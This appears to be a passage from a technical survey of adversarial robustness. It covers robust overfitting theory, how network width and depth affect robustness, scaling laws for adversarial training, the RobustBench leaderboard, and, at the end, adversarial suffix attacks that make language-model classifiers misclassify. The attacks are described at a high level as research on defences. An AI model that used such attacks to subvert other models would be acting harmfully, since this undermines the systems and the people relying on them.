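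Donhauser and colleagues' second model is adversarially trained logistic regression under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1. It has 1,000 examples with 8,000 features each, and only the first feature determines the label. Once the classifier fits every attacked training example, weakening the penalty further substantially raises test error, with or without an attack. Early stopping prevents much of this increase. The attack pushes about 8% of training examples across the true boundary, which acts like label noise, but they got similar results with attacks that never cross it. They conjecture that a large margin on every example requires weight on many irrelevant features, which an ℓ∞ attack can exploit. Flipping enough training labels to make a perfect fit impossible even improved robustness, though a well-chosen penalty always worked better.

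### Widening a network with a random first layer

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, separate the number of parameters from the number of inputs. Their random features model is a network with N hidden units and random first-layer weights, and training adjusts only the N output weights. The target is βᵀx plus noise of variance τ², where β has length 1. They train the network against ℓ2 attacks and derive its exact robust test error in the limit where N, n and d grow in proportion. In this limit, the attack again adds ε times a norm of the trained weights to the absolute error.

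When ε is close to zero, the error is lowest at infinite width, as in double descent. With three examples per input, no noise and a positive ε of up to 0.5, the best width is finite but still above n, and the error rises beyond it. With more data, the best width can be below n. One plot shows the error rising over the whole range of widths at ε = 0.1 with 100 or more examples per input.

For ε of 1 or more, the error rises with width to a peak and then falls, but it is never below the error of always predicting zero. This is due more to the strength of the attack than to the network. A calculation with Ribeiro and Schön's formula shows that when τ² = 0.5 and ε is above about 1.02, even a learner that knew β could not use any multiple of it to get a lower error than predicting zero. The results at small ε are better evidence that width itself can harm robustness. However, they come from a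 network that cannot learn its features and a linear target that needs no nonlinear features, so extra units have little to contribute.

### Long adversarial training in very wide networks

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, follow adversarial training over time in the NTK regime, using squared loss. Let K be the matrix that records how much fitting one training image changes the output on another, and k(x) the same quantities for a new image x. Averaged over random starting weights, the output at time t is

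k(x)·K⁻¹·(I − e^(−KΞ(t)))·y,

where y is the list of training labels and Ξ(t) is a diagonal matrix. In ordinary training, every diagonal entry equals t. Adversarial training gives each image its own clock, which runs faster the more the attack changes the output on that image.

Suppose two images do not affect each other, so that K is the identity matrix, and adversarial training fits their labels at 1.5 and 3 times the ordinary speed. At t = 1, it has fitted 78% of the first label and 95% of the second, compared with 63% of each in ordinary training. By t = 10, both methods have fitted both labels almost completely. Fu and Wang prove that, for small enough attacks, long adversarial training ends at the same solution as ordinary training. They regard this as the main cause of robust overfitting, and it would explain why early stopping helps.

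The predicted endpoint is too pessimistic for practical networks. PGD-trained ResNets keep most of their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 despite robust overfitting, whereas ordinarily trained networks have almost none. The prediction also depends on Fu and Wang's linearised network, in which the attack changes the size of each error but the weight gradient is still the one for the clean image. They prove that this approximates the real network when the layer widths and the number of inputs all go to infinity.

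If the gradient does include the altered input, adversarial training keeps shrinking the weights. In linear regression under an ℓ2 attack, differentiating ½(|e| + ε‖w‖₂)² gives a term

(ε² + ε|e|/‖w‖₂)·w,

which acts as a ridge penalty that adapts to the error and never falls below ε². Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives exact SGD dynamics for this problem when there are many inputs. Up to constant factors, the error evolves as in ordinary least squares with an adaptive learning rate and an adaptive ridge penalty, and if training converges, it ends at a ridge solution. Every step uses a new example, so the analysis does not cover memorisation, but it shows that the effect of the attack need not fade with time.

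Fu and Wang's own experiments suggest that infinite width does not by itself prevent robustness. Their method, Adv-NTK, sets each image's clock directly by minimising the robust loss on held-out images. The table gives accuracy under PGD at 8/255 for networks built from 12,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Architecture | Finite width, adversarial training | Infinite width, fully fitted | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
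|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.9% | 2.8% | 23.5% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| 3 convolutional layers and 1 fully connected | 12.6% | 1.3% | 26.8% |

### Benign overfitting under attack

Classifiers can sometimes memorise wrong labels and remain robust. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and still have nearly optimal clean and robust error under moderate ℓp attacks. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that the proof does not establish a small robust training error, so the classifier may not have overfitted under attack.

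Their own theorem covers two-layer networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. Each input is yμ plus noise, where y is the correct label and μ is a fixed vector, and a small share of the labels are wrong. They prove that the robust training loss approaches zero while the clean test error stays close to the share of wrong labels. The robust test error also stays close to that share if the attack budget is small enough.

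The averaging classifier from Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model behaves similarly. Suppose there are 100 training examples with a million inputs each, a μ of length 50, noise of variance 1 in each input, and 10% wrong labels. The noise in each training example adds about 10,000 to that example's margin. A wrong label makes the signal lower the margin by only about 2,000, so the classifier fits the wrong labels too. On a new example, the margin for the true class averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 108. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 10 lowers this margin by about 1,080, so the classifier still almost always predicts the true class. An attack with a budget of 20 lowers it by about 2,150, which flips roughly 92% of the answers on new examples but none on the training set.

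Making the model larger by adding inputs reduces robustness in this example. With four million inputs, the average contains twice as much noise, and the budget that cancels the typical margin falls from about 19 to about 10. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the number of hidden units hardly matters, since n only has to exceed a multiple of that number's logarithm. But the number of inputs must exceed a multiple of n², which for CIFAR-10 would be at least 2.5 billion, compared with the actual 3,072.

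Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove a similar result for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses attention to weigh them against each other. One patch contains the signal μ and the others contain noise of variance σ² per coordinate. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where d is the number of values per patch. The attacker may change every patch by up to τ in ℓ2 norm, which leads to three regimes:

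- If τ is below about ‖μ‖/log h, where h is the width of the attention layer, training proceeds almost as it would without an attack.
- If τ is larger but still below a constant multiple of ‖μ‖, the attack cancels the updates to attention. The patches keep nearly equal weights, and the transformer reduces to a linear model, which needs a stronger signal or more data.
- Larger attacks cause significant test error.

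In the first two regimes, the robust test error is at most exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²) for some constant C. If C·d·SNR² is 20, the bound is 0.7% when τ is half of ‖μ‖ and 82% when τ is nine tenths of it. Widening the attention layer slightly shrinks the first regime but does not otherwise affect the bound. The data contain no wrong labels, so this is a weaker kind of benign overfitting than in the theorem for two-layer networks.

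### Why the models disagree

Memorised noise harms robustness in Hao and Zhang's model but not in that of Wang and colleagues, mainly because the first is a regression model and the second a classifier. In both, memorisation enlarges the weights, which lets an attacker change the output more. Squared error is sensitive to every change in the output, but a classifier makes a mistake only when the change exceeds the margin. With a strong signal, the classifier can therefore stay accurate despite the memorised noise until ε becomes too large.

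Adversarial training matters less for this difference than one might expect. The averaging classifier was trained only on clean examples, and in Salehi and Hassibi's analysis of linear classifiers, adversarial training with equal ℓ2 budgets makes no difference in the limit. But in ℓ2 regression, adversarial training adds a penalty that prevents interpolation.

Stopping time explains much of the rest. Hou and colleagues, Donhauser and colleagues, and Fu and Wang all find that a model is less robust when it is trained until it fits its data completely than when training stops earlier. These results are evidence against complete fitting, which a large model allows but does not require. Only Hassani and Javanmard vary width while keeping the data and the attack fixed, and they find that extra width usually reduces robustness.

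### Solutions that exist and solutions that training finds

A network that fits every attacked training example can still be robust on new data. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that infinitely many such networks exist for two-class problems under an ℓ∞ attack. The proof assumes that the classes are at least 2ε apart, that neither label has probability close to 1/2 at any input, and that ε is small enough. If the label probabilities also vary smoothly with the input, a number of parameters proportional to n is enough. Li and colleagues needed exponentially many because they allowed arbitrary patterns of labels.

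The share of new inputs that memorised errors expose to attack depends on the input dimension. To fit a wrong label robustly, a network must misclassify a cube of side 2ε around that example, and an attacker can reach this cube from anywhere in the surrounding cube of side 4ε. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit square and ε = 0.01, 100 wrong labels can expose up to 16% of new inputs. In 3,072 dimensions, the same number of wrong labels would expose a negligible share. Real images are not evenly spread, but Shi and colleagues cite evidence that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are at least 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, far more than 8/255.

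Shi and colleagues construct these networks directly, so their theorem does not imply that gradient descent would find one. In the logistic regression of Donhauser and colleagues, gradient descent approaches the interpolating solution with the largest worst-case margin. This solution is less robust than a penalised one. The theorems for two-layer networks and vision transformers do show that gradient descent reaches a robust interpolating solution, but they assume that every training attack finds the worst-case change to the input and that the number of input features is much larger than the square of the number of training examples.

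## Experiments that vary the width and depth of the network

The solvable models lead to different conclusions about whether a larger network is more robust, so the question has to be settled by experiment for image classifiers. A controlled experiment changes only the size of the network, keeping the training images, attack and training recipe fixed, and measures robust training accuracy, robust test accuracy and the gap between them. Few studies report all three. Rice and colleagues plot robust accuracy on both training and test images for WideResNets of many widths, and Li and Li measure how the gap changes with size. Mądry and colleagues report the training loss under attack together with test accuracy. Most other studies report only test accuracy, which shows whether a larger network is more robust but not whether its gap is smaller.

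### Networks too small to train

Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network for MNIST, with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units, and trained each version separately on clean images, FGSM examples and PGD examples with a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider.

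After PGD training, the smallest MNIST networks gave every image the same label, although they became accurate classifiers when trained on clean images. PGD training worked on larger networks, and the loss on the attacked training examples fell as network size increased. Larger networks also better resisted transferred attacks, which are computed on a different network.

Mądry and colleagues attribute the need for a larger network to the shape of the decision boundary. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the squares around them that show the allowed changes, so a robust boundary has to bend around the squares. A network too small to represent such a boundary does best under attack by giving the same output for every input.

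The small networks that collapsed may still have had the capacity for a robust fit. Gradually increasing the perturbation budget kept the narrowest MNIST networks of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues from collapsing, so at least some of the extra size that adversarial training seems to need helps the optimiser get started. The falling training loss also measures only the fit to the training images.

### Double descent with width

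Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of depth 28 against PGD on CIFAR-10, with widths up to 20, the largest their hardware could run. As width increased, robust test error at the end of training followed a double-descent curve, falling, rising, and then falling again beyond a width of about 5. In ordinary training the peak is near the interpolation threshold, but here the second descent began well before the networks fitted all the attacked training images.

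Longer training still raised robust test error at every width. Doubling the width from 10 to 20, which roughly quadruples the number of weights, lowered robust test error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training. The narrower network stopped at its best checkpoint therefore had a lower error than the wider one trained to the end. Longer training and greater width both let a network fit its training data more closely, but they had opposite effects on robust test error here.

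The hump in the curve depends on the activation function. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla et al., 2021) repeated the width experiment with SiLU, which multiplies its input z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and is smooth where ReLU has a kink. With SiLU, robust test error fell steadily as the networks widened. A SiLU network of width 4 was about as robust as a ReLU network of width 15, which has roughly 14 times as many weights. At the largest widths, the two activations gave the same error.

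Singla and colleagues also compared the activations in a ResNet-18, and these results show why the gap is a poor measure of success:

| Activation | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap | Robust test accuracy, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.21 points | 51.06% |
| SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 points | 49.41% |

SiLU removed more than three quarters of the gap, almost entirely because the network fitted the training images less well. SiLU acts as a regulariser, and regularisation also tends to remove ordinary double descent. The hump is therefore probably a feature of medium-sized ReLU networks trained for too long, rather than a general effect of width on robustness.

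Increasing width probably widens the robust generalisation gap at first and then narrows it. In Li and Li's WideResNets, robust training accuracy rose by 33 points between widths 1 and 5. In comparable experiments, robust test accuracy rises by only a few points over that range, so the gap must widen a great deal. By width 10, the network fitted nearly all the attacked training images, so any further improvement on test images would narrow the gap. This may be why Li and Li saw the gap shrink in their largest networks.

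### One recipe at several sizes

Gowal and colleagues trained three sizes of network on CIFAR-10 alone and again with 100 million generated images. Their robust test accuracies at 8/255 come close to a controlled comparison:

| Network | CIFAR-10 alone | With generated images | Gain from the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | 58.50% | 7.86 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 54.44% | 63.38% | 8.94 points |
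| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 66.10% | 8.96 points |

Larger networks are more robust in both columns. The largest network gains 6.5 points over the smallest without the generated images and 7.6 points with them, so the benefits of size and data are nearly additive. The differences between sizes are far larger than the variation between runs, since ten WideResNet-28-10s trained without generated images had a standard deviation of only 0.39 points. But depth and width change together here, so the table does not separate their effects. It also omits training accuracies, so it does not show how the robust generalisation gap changed.

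Network size mattered much more when the training data were poor. In another experiment, Gowal and colleagues treated the output of an image generator as the real data. When they trained on a mix of 99% blurry Gaussian samples and 1% generator images, the WideResNet-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than the ResNet-18. The gap shrank as the share of generator images increased. Apparently, only a large network can fit the blurry images and still learn the realistic ones well.

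Entries on the RobustBench leaderboard can be used to roughly separate the effects of width and depth. Three training recipes, all without extra images, have entries for both WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-34-20. Doubling the width raised robust accuracy by 0.71, 0.77 and 0.79 percentage points. With 1 million generated images, increasing the depth from WideResNet-70-16 to WideResNet-106-16, which adds about 50% more weights, raised it by 0.38 points. Each difference is close to the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 images, and other settings may differ within a pair. Still, all four differences are positive and small, which suggests that returns diminish once a network is large.

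### When a wider network is less stable

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known case against width. It calls an image stable if no allowed change to the image alters the network's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network's answer is both correct and stable. Greater width could therefore improve clean accuracy while making answers less stable, so robust accuracy could rise or fall.

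They trained WideResNets of depth 34 with TRADES, in which the number β sets how strongly training penalises a change of answer. These are the results under 20-step PGD, with the last column giving the highest robust accuracy over six values of β:

| Width | Clean, β = 6 | Stable, β = 6 | Robust, β = 6 | Robust, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 48.01% (β = 9) |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 55.61% (β = 12) |
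| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 56.43% (β = 18) |

At the usual setting of β = 6, stability falls steadily as width increases, and the network of width 10 is slightly less robust than the one of width 5. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations and need a larger β.

The wider network is less stable because it makes fewer consistent mistakes. The share of images that a network classifies wrongly whatever the attacker does, found by subtracting the robust share from the stable share, falls from 21.5% at width 1 to 13.1% at width 10. This drop of 8.4 points is larger than the 2.1-point fall in stability, so the wider network classifies a higher share of images both correctly and stably.

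The loss of robustness between widths 5 and 10 is also uncertain, because at 0.27 points it is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.39 at width 10. Wu and colleagues also tested the networks with three other attacks, and with β = 6 the wider network was 0.6 to 0.9 points more robust under each. The same reversal occurs in their results for CIFAR-100. Their data therefore provide much stronger support for the advice to adjust β than for the claim that width can reduce robustness.

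Tuning each size separately makes the benefit of width larger. Under FAB, which gave the lowest accuracies of the four attacks on these networks, going from width 5 to width 10 added 0.55 points at β = 6 and 1.51 points when each network had its best β. Ordinary adversarial training shows a similar effect. When the increase in loss due to the attack has its usual weight of 1, PGD accuracy is 50.87% at width 5 and 50.12% at width 10. With the best weight for each width, it is 54.36% and 55.78%. Using the same settings for every size therefore controls for those settings, but favours whichever size they suit. Researchers had often chosen β on small networks, where the search takes less compute, and then used it for large ones.

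Searching six values of β at width 10 took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues propose tuning β on a thin network instead and recording the ratio between its clean loss and its robust penalty at the end of training. Their method then adjusts β as a wide network trains to keep the ratio near that value. It settled on β = 16.43 at width 10 and reached 56.46% in 50 GPU hours, including tuning the thin network.

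To explain the fall in stability, they prove that in very wide networks the slope of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH) for width m and depth H. Quadrupling the width doubles this limit. They also measured larger slopes in wider networks throughout training, which is needed because an upper limit alone doesn't show that the slope grows.

### Where the extra weights go

Two networks with the same number of weights can differ in robustness by more than the usual gain from doubling the width. A WideResNet has three stages of blocks. Each stage after the first halves the image's height and width and doubles the number of filters, so the last stage has about three quarters of the weights but only about a third of the computation.

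Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the depth of each stage of WideResNet-34-10 separately, using 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. They trained all 125 resulting networks against PGD. Some networks with 20 million weights were more robust than those with over 80 million, and robustness varied by about 6 points among networks with around 20 million weights. The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half as many weights as the standard design, which ranked 45th. Adding blocks to the first two stages improved robustness, while adding them to the last reduced it. However, removing the last stage altogether lowered robustness by about 2 points.

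Narrowing the last stage worked equally well and saved more weights. Huang and colleagues reduced its width from 10 to 4, kept this shape, and scaled the whole network up and down:

| Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

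The first fourfold increase in weights added 3.2 points of robustness, the second added 0.9, and the third added only 0.4. Huang and colleagues used the same recipe for all sizes, so tuning each size separately might have kept robustness rising for longer.

The advantage of the new shape is smaller under stronger attacks. The largest network in the table was 2.3 points more robust than a standard WideResNet-34-12 of similar size under 20-step PGD, but only 0.9 points more robust under AutoAttack. Training with TRADES raised the AutoAttack advantage to 1.6 points. Huang and colleagues ranked the 125 networks by test accuracy, which tends to overstate how good the top-ranked network is, but similar changes improved three other architectures.

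Their explanation is that extra layers and filters increase the network's Lipschitz constant, and that the last stage affects it most because it is closest to the output. They prove that an upper bound on this constant grows with width and depth when the weights are random. In trained networks, shrinking the last stage made the output less sensitive to attacks. But shrinking the second stage also lowered the measured sensitivity of the whole network without making it more robust, so sensitivity alone cannot explain which widths and depths make a network robust. The early stages seem to need enough capacity to learn from attacked images.

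*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reached a similar result after testing 343 depth configurations and 512 width configurations. It recommends networks with half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others, and a widening factor 2.5 times as large in the second stage as in the last. For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. The effect of adding depth or width therefore depends on where the layers and filters go, and on whether the comparison fixes the number of weights or the amount of computation.

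### Depth and the starting weights

In theory, the effect of depth can even change sign with the size of the random starting weights. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, analyse how much a small random change to the input moves the output of an ordinarily trained, fully connected ReLU network. For He initialisation, in which the starting weights have variance 2/m in layers of width m, their upper bound per unit of perturbation is proportional to

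√(L³m/d)·e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d),

for L layers, d inputs and o outputs. As m grows, the square root in the first term increases and the exponential shrinks, so the bound peaks at m = L³/2 and then falls to a constant. With ten layers, the peak is at 500 units per layer. Depth makes the bound worse. LeCun initialisation halves the variance of the starting weights, which multiplies the bound by 0.707 for every layer beyond the second, so depth now improves it.

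Zhu and colleagues found both patterns in networks trained on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 units. In two-layer networks whose weights moved far from their starting values, increasing the width helped across this whole range.

These results are of little use for understanding adversarial training, because random changes do far less harm than attacks. The benefit of depth under LeCun initialisation is also partly an effect of scale. With ReLU, this initialisation multiplies the signal by 0.707 at each layer, so an untrained network's output shrinks along with its sensitivity, and shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change the network's answers. Zhu and colleagues also note that deep networks with these starting weights are hard to train.

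### Vision transformers

There is much less evidence on how size affects vision transformers. RobustBench lists three sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer, from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022). The small, medium and large versions all have 12 layers and reach 56.14%, 57.27% and 57.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy rises from 90.06% to 91.73%. As with the WideResNets, the gain in robust accuracy is modest and shrinks as the network grows. All three versions used extra training data, so their results are not comparable with those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

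## Scaling laws: model size, data and compute together

Gowal and colleagues found that a larger network and more training images both improve robustness, and that the two gains are nearly additive. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such formulas to more than 200 adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10 and used them to decide how to allocate a given amount of computation.

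### A grid of networks and generated images

They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on seven sets of generated images. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. The FID ranged from 1.65 for the best set to 35.54 for the worst. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million images and TRADES training against a ten-step attack. The loss in the formulas is the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step PGD attack.

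The networks were trained on almost every image only once, whereas standard training passes through CIFAR-10 about 200 times. They therefore had little opportunity to memorise images, so the loss on each new batch is a fair estimate of the loss on new images from the same generator. The remaining robust generalisation gap comes mainly from differences between generated and real images, so the formula needs a measure of image quality.

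### The formula

With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, the main formula is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Image quality affects the last two terms:

B′ = B·(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E·(1 + FID)^ε.

The fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23, E = 0.48, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Worse images therefore raise the minimum loss E′. They also lower B′, so adding more of them makes less difference.

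For a network with 267 million weights, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.76, the three loss terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, which add up to 0.74 before rounding. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with the fitted line 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives about 71%. By this formula, making the network infinitely large would add only about five percentage points if the images stayed the same, while training the original network on unlimited images of the same quality would add about eight.

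They fitted five of the constants to 40 runs on the best images, and the two quality constants to runs on three other image sets. The formula then accurately predicted the loss on two sets they had left out of the fitting. It fitted the worst images poorly, so they also devised a more complex formula in which low quality limits the benefit of extra images sooner.

### Dividing a compute budget

Ordinary training takes about three times as much computation per image as a forward pass, which only computes the network's scores. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about 27 times as much: 20 for the attack steps, one for the clean scores that the attack uses, and six for the TRADES loss and its gradient. In these experiments, the total was very close to

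7,822·N·D operations.

The usual estimate of training compute for language models is 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or pieces of words. The attack accounts for a factor of nine in the difference from this estimate. The remaining factor of about 145 comes from convolutional layers applying each weight at many positions in the image.

For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term. Since α and β are nearly equal, the two terms should be about equal too. In the example above, the size term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.11, so the network is too large for its training set. The same computation could train a network with 79 million weights on 338 million images, which would make both terms about 0.08 and lower the total loss slightly.

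The best number of weights grows as the 0.48 power of the compute budget, and the best number of images as the 0.52 power. If the budget grows 100 times, the best number of weights grows about 9 times and the best number of images about 11 times. A separate fit for the worst images gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so the same increase in budget requires about 29 times the weights and 3.5 times the images. This agrees with Gowal and colleagues' finding that network size matters more when the training images are poor.

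Returns diminish quickly because both exponents in the loss formula are small. Halving the loss terms for model size and data takes about 18 times as many weights and 20 times as many images, which requires about 370 times the computation.

### What the trained networks achieved

The earlier record, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, was 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image.

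If the earlier network saw 100 million images during training, the formula predicts a gain of less than half a percentage point from dividing the computation better, but the measured gain was 0.9 points. Bartoldson and colleagues also had a larger supply of generated images, from three generators, which may explain the rest. Better evidence for the formula is that, among several networks they trained with this budget, AutoAttack accuracy fell as network size increased. They also estimate that a network half the best size can match the best-sized network's loss with only about 10% more training computation.

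The largest network in the study, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights, trained on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The 500 million include repeats, and about one in eight came from CIFAR-10, so each original CIFAR-10 image appeared roughly 1,250 times. Another network reached 71.7% robust accuracy without any original images in its training set, although the image generators had been trained on them.

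### A limit near 90%

With perfect images (an FID of zero) and unlimited computation, the main formula gives a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. For images with an FID of 1.76, the limit is about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. That is about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 high-end GPUs, or about 700 million times the computation used for their largest network.

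The exact limit depends on the choice of formula. The more complex formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52 with perfect images, or about 87% accuracy. The simple power-law fit has no minimum loss. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the main formula's minimum of 0.56 for those images. Progress from computation alone would be slow under all the fits, but the runs do not come close enough to the supposed limit to confirm it.

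### Images that no longer fit their labels

Part of the limit could come from the test itself. A change of 8/255 is supposed to preserve an image's true label, but an attack on a robust network sometimes makes the object unrecognisable or turns it into a different one. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images invalid because the original label is no longer correct.

To find out how common such images are, they used the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 chose a class for each attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the clean versions. On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 points below their accuracy on the clean ones, while GPT-4 classified 44% of the attacked images correctly.

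The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges classified it correctly, or if one did with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges classified the image as the same wrong object, and the rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the limit from the main formula. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks:

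- All three people belonged to the research team, and nobody tested the assumption about the other 7,371 images.
- They also misjudged more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The images were a difficult selection, including 632 that the network misclassified even without an attack.
- The attack targeted the network, not the people. Their accuracy on these images therefore does not measure how well people would resist an attack designed for them, and images made to fool another network could give a different figure.
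- Removing invalid images only from those the network got wrong can only raise its score. The judges did not look for invalid images among the ones it got right.

The study makes a good case that some attacked images have misleading labels, so 100% robust accuracy may be the wrong target at this budget. Their share is much less certain. Training attacks can also produce such images. In one example, the ten-step training attack turned a picture of a horse into something that could pass for a dog. The network would then learn to label it a horse, which resembles the excessive certainty that Dong and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

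### When computation grows without new data

A few months earlier, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had been even more pessimistic about computation in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, and added one million generated images in some runs. They then fitted a power law to the most robust network in each of 19 ranges of computation, and found that AutoAttack accuracy grew as computation to the power 0.01. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in computation raises an accuracy of 57% to only about 60%, while electricity use rises about 80-fold.

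The best network trained by Debenedetti and colleagues reached 60.14%. Taken literally, the power law implies that getting from there to 73.71% would take about 700 million times as much computation, and even an exponent of 0.015 would require nearly 800,000 times as much. Yet the largest run of Bartoldson and colleagues used only about 35 times as much as the largest run in the earlier study, counting each of that study's 400 epochs as 50,000 images. The main difference is probably the data. Debenedetti and colleagues used extra computation for larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes over at most about a million images, while Bartoldson and colleagues added new images as their networks grew.

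Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this. In their runs with generated images, accuracy grew faster with compute and network size mattered more. The loss function and weight averaging mattered more in the runs without generated images.

They also failed to reproduce one of the published results they built on. Using the same architecture and, as far as they could tell, the same settings as Gowal and colleagues, they got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%. This gap is larger than most effects of network size in controlled comparisons. They trained each configuration only once, because a single run of the largest network took more than 16 days on four GPUs.

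### The current record and ImageNet

In April 2026, RobustBench still listed the 73.71% network first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The next entry adds a step called MeanSparse to the same network. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) proposed this step in *MeanSparse* to make a trained network more robust without retraining. It replaces each internal value that is close to its training-set average with that average, on the theory that such small variations help the attacker more than the classifier.

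The step also makes the network's response flat around each average, so the gradient there is zero. AutoAttack then overestimates robustness, as the leaderboard shows after attacks that work around the missing gradients:

| Network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

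In both cases the reported gain became a loss. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit attacks of this kind because new defences may otherwise adapt to AutoAttack.

ImageNet is a harder test of scale than CIFAR-10. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224, each image has 49 times as many values, and the standard perturbation budget is 4/255. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes adversarially trained Swin transformers, a type of vision transformer, as the most robust networks of the time. Amini and colleagues reported that the best AutoAttack accuracy in mid-2024 was 59.56%. In Bunzel's comparison of July 2026, robust accuracy ranged from 26% to about 64%. One of the stronger entries, a large Swin transformer with MeanSparse, had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 results give reason to doubt the robust figure.

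Because the budget and the number of classes differ, these accuracies do not show how the CIFAR-10 scaling law carries over. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest testing it on vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

### Adversarial training of language models

Language models allow comparisons over a much wider range of sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) covers models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on binary classification tasks such as spam detection. The attacker may add a short string of text to the input, so the attack is limited by the length of that string instead of by ε. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify.

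Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million weights but less than 20% of the time against one from the same family with nearly 12 billion. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task of comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference.

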